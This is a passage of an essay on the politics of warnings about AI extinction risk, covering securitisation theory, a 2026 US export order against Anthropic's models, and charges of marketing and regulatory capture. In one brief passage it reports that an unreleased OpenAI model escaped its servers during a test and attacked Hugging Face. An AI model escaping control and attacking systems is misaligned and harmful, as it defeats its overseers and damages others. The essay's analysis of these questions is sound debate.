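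People must also judge whether to follow expected value at all when probabilities are tiny. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people would keep the wallet. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent answer, and suggest that researchers require a danger to meet a minimum standard of plausibility before giving it serious attention.

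Many people who worry about AI avoid the puzzle by arguing that the probability is not tiny. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight million people now alive, and a government can care about that without a special theory about the far future. This seems to be the better argument for priority because it doesn't rely on the most contested values, but it depends entirely on the estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord's much-quoted figure for the coming century is one in six, and it covers every kind of existential catastrophe from every cause. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting it as the chance of extinction and that nobody can check how accurate it is. Nobody can check a confident estimate near zero either.

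Writers also tend to drop the "if" from these arguments. They begin with what would follow *if* machines escaped human control, and a few pages later treat the escape as something to plan for. Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe this with a borrowed phrase, "radical foreshortening of the conditional". They found many bold claims with little support, but they searched for papers in September 2024 and so missed later work on more capable systems.

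### Whose catastrophe, and whose experts?

Cremer and Kemp think the study of extinction is overdue. What they object to is the ethics that came with it. They describe the field's founding approach as a combination of three views:

- Transhumanism favours exploring ways of living that go beyond the human.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the best world is the one with the most well-being in total, whoever has it.
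- Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk has these values built in, because it includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A world in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Few voters would put those two outcomes in the same category. Later definitions refer more vaguely to humanity's "potential", but somebody still has to say which potential matters. Cremer and Kemp argue that the vagueness only makes the values harder to see.

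They concede that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they question who gets to apply it to everyone else. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and its members advise governments. They therefore want researchers to treat how likely extinction is and which futures are worth having as separate questions, and to give the public a say in the second.

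These values also affect policy. Ord treats AI as the largest source of existential risk this century, yet he recommends research on building human-level AI safely over delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp suspect this reflects an unstated belief that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply lines. After a 1976 treaty banned hostile weather modification, research on it seems to have dwindled. A weapon of doubtful use was probably easier to give up than AI would be, but the example shows that governments can sometimes stop pursuing a technology.

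The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise talk of existential risk by tracing it to seven movements. They group these under the acronym TESCREAL, which Bareis and colleagues spell out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, part of a series on eugenics, makes a similar argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) This history helps to explain what some of the field's founders hoped for, but it is poor evidence about whether the machines are dangerous. Häggström's basic case for the danger has no premise about space colonies or posthumans, so a reader could reject all seven movements and still find it convincing.

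The objection about power is harder to dismiss. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that calling AI an existential threat makes concentrated power look like a tragic necessity. Public debate seems like a luxury if extinction is at stake, and if superintelligence is coming anyway, the public can only hope that the most responsible people build it first, a role that the people building it volunteer for. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." He also argues that calling "alignment" the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, which leaves little room to ask whether anyone should build it.

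Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that opponents of AI can strengthen the same story without meaning to. In an ordinary moral panic, as sociologists describe it, respectable people denounce some marginal group as a danger to society. Here, they say, the people raising the alarm include the heads of the companies that make the product. When these executives warn that software could destroy civilisation, they also attest to its power, whether or not that is their motive. Protesters who denounce "AI" as one autonomous force then reinforce this picture. They treat a chatbot, a camera that recognises faces and a program that sorts job applications as a single thing, which obscures the people who chose to build and use each of them.

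These criticisms apply more to the companies than to the campaigners. O'Sullivan wants developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Much of the movement that warns of extinction wants the same. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence presents it as something people can stop, and would give the public a say. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and conclude that a few firms should have much less power over it.

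The simplest reply to the critics is that a danger can be real no matter who warns of it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, before the extinction statement appeared, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation. This suggests that concern extends beyond experts and transhumanists, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because answering a poll commits no one to anything and the question did not ask what people would give up. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. Agreement weakens when the aim is to protect humanity's "potential", or when reducing the risk means surveillance, slower growth or a government monopoly.

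Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie also make the distraction argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and it raises a further question about where attention goes. A person can think the warnings are true and still object to the powers that people claim on the basis of them.

### A threat to humanity or a threat to the nation?

Securitisation theorists ask what is supposedly under threat. In the extinction statement, it is humanity. Buzan and Wæver call this *macrosecuritisation*, the presentation of a threat to something larger than a single state. Defence officials more often speak of a threat to the nation. Rival states have a reason to slow down together if they see AI itself as the threat, but each has a reason to speed up if the threat is a rival with better AI.

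*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) is the most detailed study of this language. Its authors labelled passages in 25 American texts and statements from government, technical organisations and the press with thirty codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each appeared. They distinguish the language of threat, which names an enemy and justifies emergency action, from the language of risk, which describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions.

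Two official documents show the contrast. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and 1.60% of those in President Biden's 2023 executive order. "Regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. The commission's report refers to China 696 times. These counts reflect each document's subject, and a national security commission will write about rivals and weapons whatever it thinks of AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also noticed more threat language under Trump's first administration and more risk language under Biden, but call the pattern inconclusive.

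The study found that scientists mostly spoke of humanity. The clearest cases are the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers, which warn of catastrophe but ask for international rules and technical research. The study puts the extinction statement in the more alarming category, where AI is presented as a threat to humanity that requires exceptional action. That seems too strong, because a securitising move must demand measures outside normal politics, and the statement contains no such demand.

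Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) does make such a demand. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later founded an AI investment firm, argued that superintelligence was close and that the US government would have to take charge of building it. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on a forum for effective altruists, Deogin (2024) reports that the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one refers unambiguously to the danger AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner wrote that he lost the most sleep over the possibility that China or another adversary would steal the key model just before AI began rapidly improving itself.

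Deogin argues that such an essay helps to create the world it describes, because a government that believes its survival depends on reaching superintelligence first will race even if nobody is racing against it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains the general mechanism with the sociologists' example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt societies before the technology does.

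Deogin relies on a 2023 thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears to show that the national framing is dangerous. Sears examined ten attempts to get great powers to treat an issue as a threat to all humanity. The issues included atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. In the attempts that failed, the case for protecting the nation won out over the case for protecting humanity. After 1945, for example, proposals for international control of atomic energy failed because governments feared losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons.

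Ten cases cannot show which way the causation runs. Intense rivalry between states might produce both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Aschenbrenner's defenders can also argue that China really is competing and that a country that slows down alone may lose. Deogin thinks Aschenbrenner was too pessimistic about cooperation and gave too little thought to a pause. Deogin also finds it strange that Aschenbrenner counts himself in the company of Oppenheimer and Szilard, who helped create the atomic bomb and then failed to bring it under international control.

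Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer evidence that complicates Deogin's case. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme on national security grounds, partly to keep the technology from spreading to its adversaries, and states negotiated the treaty banning such weapons only afterwards. Something similar could happen with AI. If Washington made companies guard their models against Chinese spies, it would also keep the models from terrorists. A rule against helping users design pathogens protects everyone, even if a government adopts it for national security. But a state that cares mostly about winning has reasons to neglect safety, and one that thinks it is about to lose might even attack its rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the measures a government chooses matter more than whether it says it is protecting humanity or the nation.

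Most of this work concerns American texts, so China appears in it mainly as a threat to the United States. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, is an exception. It argues that Beijing presented AI as a security matter largely to mobilise its own local officials, companies and public. On that account, talk of security is partly a way to prompt domestic action, as it can be in Washington. China has also accepted the other framing, since it endorsed the Bletchley declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, and one of the International Dialogues produced its statement in Beijing.

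### The order against Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government took a step that offers a test of all this. In April, Anthropic had held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking, and let only selected organisations use it to secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI examined whether the fears were overhyped. It found that the model was really better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards.

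Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not demand a general shutdown. But Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

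Officials cited national security but gave few details. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) links the order to concerns about the models' security capabilities. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the controls ended after the department reviewed its national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials never told the company why they had imposed the controls, and notes that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The order could have had as much to do with the company as with its models. Even Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, an entry in a database of government measures, cites Anthropic's statement as its source for what the order required.

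None of these accounts mentions extinction. The order also sorted users by nationality, which suggests a concern with national security instead. A system that might escape human control is no safer in American hands, but a government might well want to keep a military advantage or a tool for breaking into computers from foreigners. Cyberattack is therefore the most likely justification, though without published reasons this remains an inference.

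Securitisation theory explains part of this episode, since officials invoked security and took an exceptional measure with very little explanation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2019 thesis by Jade Leung that predicted export controls of this kind on AI developers. But in the classic sequence, someone argues that survival is at stake, and an audience then accepts or rejects the argument. Here officials issued the order without ever making that argument publicly. Anthropic's compliance with a legal order does not show that it accepted the reasons for it. Some scholars allow that officials can securitise an issue by handling it as a threat, without making a speech about it. The order fits that version of the theory well, but so would almost any drastic security measure, which makes the version harder to disprove. Export controls are also an established legal power that the department used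 in a new way, so it is difficult to say where normal politics ended.

O'Sullivan's argument fits these events less well. He expected warnings of catastrophe to leave authority with the firms that build AI, but a government department overruled one of them for 18 days. He was right that the public would have little say. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in limiting a power the government had just used to shut down its best products. It was also asking for published rules that people can argue about, which critics of emergency powers usually want.

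Cremer and Kemp fear that such powers, once used, become permanent. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions saw more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The Anthropic order ended quickly, so it is not yet an example of this pattern, but its effects may outlast it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats the order as an escalation and recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

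### Other ways to treat a grave danger

A government can take the danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk, with safety margins, monitoring and long-term planning, and hope that AI will eventually become a matter for ordinary regulation. They point out that the reporting duties in Biden's order resembled those that drug companies and aircraft makers already face. But they think a government would probably have to securitise AI before it could register and control every system above a certain level of capability. The language of risk also has a drawback, because an emergency can end, whereas officials may manage a risk for ever, which can leave people permanently uneasy and get them used to being watched.

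In *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, Kivimäki (2025) proposes an alternative, *peacification*. He argues that when leaders talk about security, they ask who is threatening us and how to stop them, which leads to the use of power and a refusal to compromise. When they talk about peace, he argues, they look at the relationship that makes each side threaten the other, which leads to dialogue, restraint and concessions. He compared the language of US presidents from 1993 to 2014 with deaths from organised violence, and found that deaths tended to rise with talk of security and fall with talk of peace. The causation may run the other way, since presidents presumably talk more about security when a war is already going badly, and Kivimäki says his evidence does not prove causation.

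He developed the idea for wars and excludes threats such as pandemics because nobody can make peace with a virus, so it can apply to only part of the problem with AI. The race between the United States and China is a relationship in his sense, and each side's fear of the other drives much of it. The two governments could warn each other of serious accidents or agree to limit the most dangerous kinds of training, and each would have to give something up. Those steps would do little against a criminal with a stolen model or a system that had stopped obeying its developers.

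## Who gains from warning about AI, and who gains from dismissing the warning?

Almost every response to a grave danger from AI would cost some people money and give others influence. When Anthropic asked for published rules after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, critics could answer that the company had wanted rules for years, and that the ones it wanted tended to suit it. People who call the danger overblown also have interests, and the fullest account of how those interests might work was written before ChatGPT was released.

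### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum wrote in 2018 that people might exploit doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) as others had exploited doubt about tobacco and climate change. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank he directs, summarises his account in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*.

Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the question better, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as stopping a law. The same sentence can express either, and one speaker can have both aims. Baum takes no side on whether the sceptics are right, and he allows that politicised scepticism might do some good if it prevented a law that would have made things worse.

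His model was the *tobacco strategy*. When studies in the 1950s linked smoking with cancer, cigarette companies only had to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled and that governments should wait, not prove that smoking was safe. Other industries, with help from ideological opponents of regulation, later did the same with acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. ExxonMobil is the most useful example, because its scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. A gap between what people privately believe and what they say publicly is much better evidence of politicised scepticism than the fact that they profit from doubt.

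In 2018 Baum saw only hints of this in AI. One came from academics protecting their field. Early AI researchers had promised too much, and after the critical Lighthill report of 1973 the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI research. Researchers who remembered such slumps, known as AI winters, had reason to play down superintelligence in case they lost their grants after another disappointment. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects similar worries about hype and cites one author who suggested that experts play down human-level AI to calm the public.

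Public intellectuals may also gain from dismissing the warning. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, dismissed the danger in a way that supported his wider story of human progress. Baum thought the reasoning was poor but conceded that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Poor reasoning alone does not show that someone is politicising the issue.

Baum's last hint was that two corporate leaders, Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, had made light of superintelligence. One observer guessed that Zuckerberg wanted people to think of software as harmless, but Baum called this guess conjecture. He also cited a survey of 45 projects to build human-level AI, of which only two dismissed the risks.

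The argument was still fairly polite. Sceptics ran no advertising campaigns, and when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in which Bostrom was compared to Donald Trump, he added an apology.

### The forecast eight years on

Baum listed several conditions that would make politicised scepticism more likely or more effective. Most of them now hold.

| Condition | Situation by late 2026 |
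|---|---|
| Regulation threatens profits | Yes. Several US states have binding laws, and AI companies have large revenues to protect |
| Companies can afford a campaign | Yes |
| Shareholders press for returns | Increasingly. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public |
| Opponents of regulation take up the cause | Yes, including advisers to President Trump |
| Research cannot easily settle the question | Still true of extinction, less true of hacking and other abilities that people can test |
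| The technology's builders supply the doubt | Mostly no. Many of them warn instead |
| AI companies control major media | Yes, though it is unclear whether they use that control to spread doubt |

Surprisingly, people who build AI have joined in warning about it. Baum expected them to be a lasting source of persuasive sceptics, because the people who understand AI best are often those building it, whereas outside experts assess the risks of tobacco and climate change. But in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) reports that within days employees of every major lab had signed an open letter asking for time to deal with the risks. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

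Baum allowed for this. He wrote that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials. The idea is sensible, but it means his theory fits both companies that deny the danger and companies that loudly warn of it. Judging whether a company is acting out of self-interest therefore requires evidence beyond its statements.

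The idea of politicised scepticism can also be used politically. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls the legitimacy of the risk "undeniable" and lists ways to reduce scepticism in general, including reputational penalties and legal requirements. Baum had reviewed these as remedies for misinformation, and he considered intellectual scepticism essential to scholarship. Treating every doubter as a tobacco lobbyist ignores his valuable distinction between intellectual and politicised scepticism.

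### The charges against those who warn

The simplest charge is that warnings are marketing because, as Luccioni and LaCroix noted, they also present the product as powerful. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 "also reads as a positioning statement". Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported that a critic had called Anthropic's warnings pure hype, and described the company as presenting itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI and xAI.

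In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He offers this as a way to make rivals behave better, and it may well be one. Their reasons also show that a reputation for caution helps a company hire when good engineers are very expensive.

A more serious charge is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated industry, or some of its firms, shapes the rules for its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week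 later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported an exemption in California's SB 53 for developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the claim that the law was meant to crush small firms, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic wants rules that burden its large rivals.

Sacks has since given a better example in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), where he objects to calling Chinese open models tainted by theft because American companies build on them too. Anyone can download and modify an open model, which makes it cheap competition for a company that sells access to a closed one. That company would gain from restrictions on open models even if every security argument for the restrictions were sound.

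In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen explained warnings about AI using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold it illegally. In Andreessen's version, sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from competitors are the bootleggers. One merit of the theory is that it doesn't assume the Baptists are lying. Andreessen had a financial interest in the debate himself, because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

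Donor-funded advocacy is the third target. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards a focus on extinction risk and towards licensing rules that would help the leading labs, some of which had personal or financial ties to the funders. Horizon denied that it promoted a particular view of AI risk. The reporting showed that the fellows had access, which matters in offices with few technical staff, but not that any of them had changed a law. Two months later Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society, which raises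 the same concern about funders' influence.

OpenAI acted on this sort of suspicion in 2025, while Musk was suing it over its plans to move away from its original nonprofit structure. Its lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a subpoena demanding his private messages with California legislators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

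It is fair to ask who pays a campaigner, but asking through a court order burdens a small organisation whatever the answer is. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

### What marketing would look like

The marketing charge and the capture charge often come from the same people, but they predict different conduct. A company that warns only to attract customers should support rules that sound serious but bind nobody, oppose rules that would hurt it, and stop warning once the warnings cost it money. A company that wants capture should support binding rules, so long as they hurt its rivals more. Lobbying for a strict law is therefore evidence against the marketing charge, but it may be evidence for the capture charge. A sincere company should accept rules that hurt it as much as its rivals,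 and take some expensive precautions without waiting for them to do the same.

OpenAI's early record fits the marketing charge fairly well. Its turn from asking Congress for regulation to opposing SB 1047 is one example. Another came to light in June 2023, when TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. But the ExxonMobil comparison works in Altman's favour. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he told Musk in a private email that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and suggested that someone other than Google should build it first. So he was expressing the worry before he had a product to sell. (He was also pitching a new laboratory to a rich man who was known to share the worry.)

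Anthropic's record is more mixed, and 2026 added a lot to it. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) compares the company's losses from the withheld model, the Pentagon's supply chain label and the Commerce Department's order with its weaker safety pledge and its filing to sell shares. All of these came within six months.

The costs Anthropic has borne are imperfect evidence that it believes its own warnings. Its dispute with the Pentagon began when it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal suggests the company will lose money over a principle, but that principle had little to do with extinction. Withholding Mythos Preview delayed sales but also brought enormous publicity.

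Legislation is a better test, because a law binds a company after the publicity has faded. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* credits Anthropic with helping to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which apply to the company. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) counters that Anthropic opposed the tougher SB 1047, but that is only partly right. Anthropic first asked for changes, including that the state not be able to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of the changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This was lukewarm support for a weakened bill, whereas OpenAI opposed the bill outright. Critics whose case appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuse Anthropic of a longer pattern of opposing strong oversight while publicly supporting it, and of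 quietly dropping commitments from its own safety policy, such as one to plan for pauses.

### The call to slow down and the leaked bill

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Without waiting for anyone else, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. He writes that the evaluators had started work by November.

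*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that every proposal in his plan benefits Anthropic. It also argues that the company could revise any proposal that became inconvenient, whereas governments require banks to accept resident supervisors. Karpf writes that an evaluator stationed at Anthropic, earning a fifth as much as the people at the next desk, will eventually apply for a job there. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

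Amodei's essay gives this theory some support. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company loses little if its competitors slow down too. But on this theory the companies behind should object, and Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Their approval is only weak evidence against the theory, because they gave up nothing by expressing it.

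In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its publication was an unplanned and much harder test of whether Anthropic would keep to its own standard. The company's June policy framework said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.

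The draft fell well short of this. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model. The court would have given no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm to the developer. While an aircraft maker has to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers, the draft would have required the government to show that a model was dangerous. The tobacco companies relied on a similar burden of proof, and Baum warned against letting AI companies exploit one.

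Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the threshold in California's SB 53, which is fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the figures as California's own. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to limit when the government may act.

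Cimino promised changes to the language on state law in a reply that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He defended a meaningful role for courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, which is a reasonable fear after the 18-day order against Fable 5. Mowshowitz answers that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so officials need to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, in a quick court challenge.

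The leaked bill looks more like ordinary self-protection by Anthropic, which had just had a bad experience with the government, than marketing or regulatory capture. It does not fit the marketing charge because Anthropic was circulating it privately. It barely fits capture because weak evaluators and a high bar for blocking models would protect rivals as much as Anthropic. The safety movement's response counts against the idea that campaigners work for Anthropic. Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

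In November Amodei proposed tougher principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On the evidence so far, its leaders probably believe their warnings and also protect the business. People in many industries do the same, and that is a good reason not to let them write the rules alone.

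### The prospectus

The document Anthropic filed to sell shares might seem like the best guide to what it really thinks, because a company that misleads investors can be sued. In the passages Lansing quotes, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also tells investors that it argues for rules that could slow its own growth, and that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny.

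But lawyers put almost anything into a list of risk factors, because leaving out a risk is more dangerous than including a remote one. The wording also carefully attributes concerns about extinction to people inside and outside the company, without saying whether the company agrees. The admission about lobbying is more informative, since few companies tell prospective shareholders that they are asking governments to slow them down. An employee who gives up a job to issue a warning, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic that September, offers better evidence of belief than either disclosure.

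### The same test for dismissals

Conduct can also help distinguish honest scepticism from politicised scepticism. An honest sceptic is likely to say things that sometimes hurt their own side, and to change position when the evidence changes. Someone who uses doubt to avoid regulation is likely to call every proposed rule premature, whatever happens.

Sacks has an obvious interest in dismissing the warning. He is a venture capitalist, and in November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that he had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the president on it. Sacks rejected the report's suggestion of a conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic". The remark fits the politicised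 account, but a sincere sceptic might well have said it too.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the labs to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, and to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. Liability could be expensive for the industry, so his proposal would do more than leave companies alone. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, and no one would be left to sue after an extinction.

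Sacks's challenge to the labs is a slightly unfair test of their sincerity. A company that sincerely feared a race might still refuse to stop alone, because a more careless rival could take its place. That reasoning is also very convenient for the company. Outsiders can check whether the company takes easier steps that don't depend on its rivals, such as admitting independent evaluators and publishing what they find.

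Other sceptics do better on the test. Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, argued that language models were a dead end while his employer was spending billions on them. This was awkward for Meta, and it is the sort of statement that a corporate sceptic would have avoided. (He later founded a company to pursue a different approach, so he now has a commercial reason to say it.)

Wakefield, a geographer, is closer to Baum's public intellectual. She reads the warnings as a bid for authority by people who want to supervise everyone else, and treats alarm about AI as a successor to alarm about the climate. She prefers an open technological frontier to guardrails. The dispute is mostly about values, and she acknowledges that some of the risks are real. Like Pinker's, her argument supports a larger story, but we can't infer from that whether she believes it.

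Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, is one of the clearest examples of intellectual scepticism on the subject. An artist and researcher, he attended meetings on AI risk and thought the evidence for superintelligence flimsy, but he rejected the idea that the people there were frauds. Although his motives were good, his description of current AI as "hopelessly stupid" looked wrong the following year, as models took over most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

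### How much should a motive count?

A speaker's motive affects how much a listener can learn from a statement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some model is dangerous, and then hears a warning. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give it if the model is dangerous, compared with if it is safe. The percentages in this table are invented.

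| Speaker | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Company that gains from warning | 90% | 75% | 12% |
| Company that always warns | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Company that loses money by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

In the first row, for example, the expert gives a true warning 8% of the time (10% × 80%) and a false one 18% of the time (90% × 20%), so the chance that a warning is true is 8 ÷ 26, or about 31%. A warning from the company that always warns leaves the belief at 10%. People who treat a selfish motive as proof that a danger is imaginary are mistaken, because a warning should lower the belief only if the company is more likely to warn about safe models than about dangerous ones.

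The same arithmetic applies to dismissals. Suppose a speaker who profits from AI would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 75% of the time. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, hearing this speaker call it safe lowers that estimate to about 8.5%.

The last row of the table explains why statements that go against the speaker's interests matter, but making one shows only that the speaker believes the warning, not that the warning is correct. People who already fear AI are more likely to join a company founded on that fear, so a thousand sincere employees may count as far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

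Where possible, it is better to look at evidence that does not depend on anyone's word. Investigators can examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack regardless of what OpenAI or its critics hoped to gain from it. Cigarette companies' profits explained why they denied that smoking caused cancer, but proving them wrong required studies of smokers and non-smokers.

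## How does media attention decide which AI risks are debated?

Most of what the public knows about AI's dangers comes from newspapers, television and social media. Few people will ever read the logs of the Hugging Face attack, for example. Editors and popular online accounts therefore have a lot of influence over which dangers people think about. Researchers usually start measuring this influence by counting articles.

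### How much of the news is about extinction?

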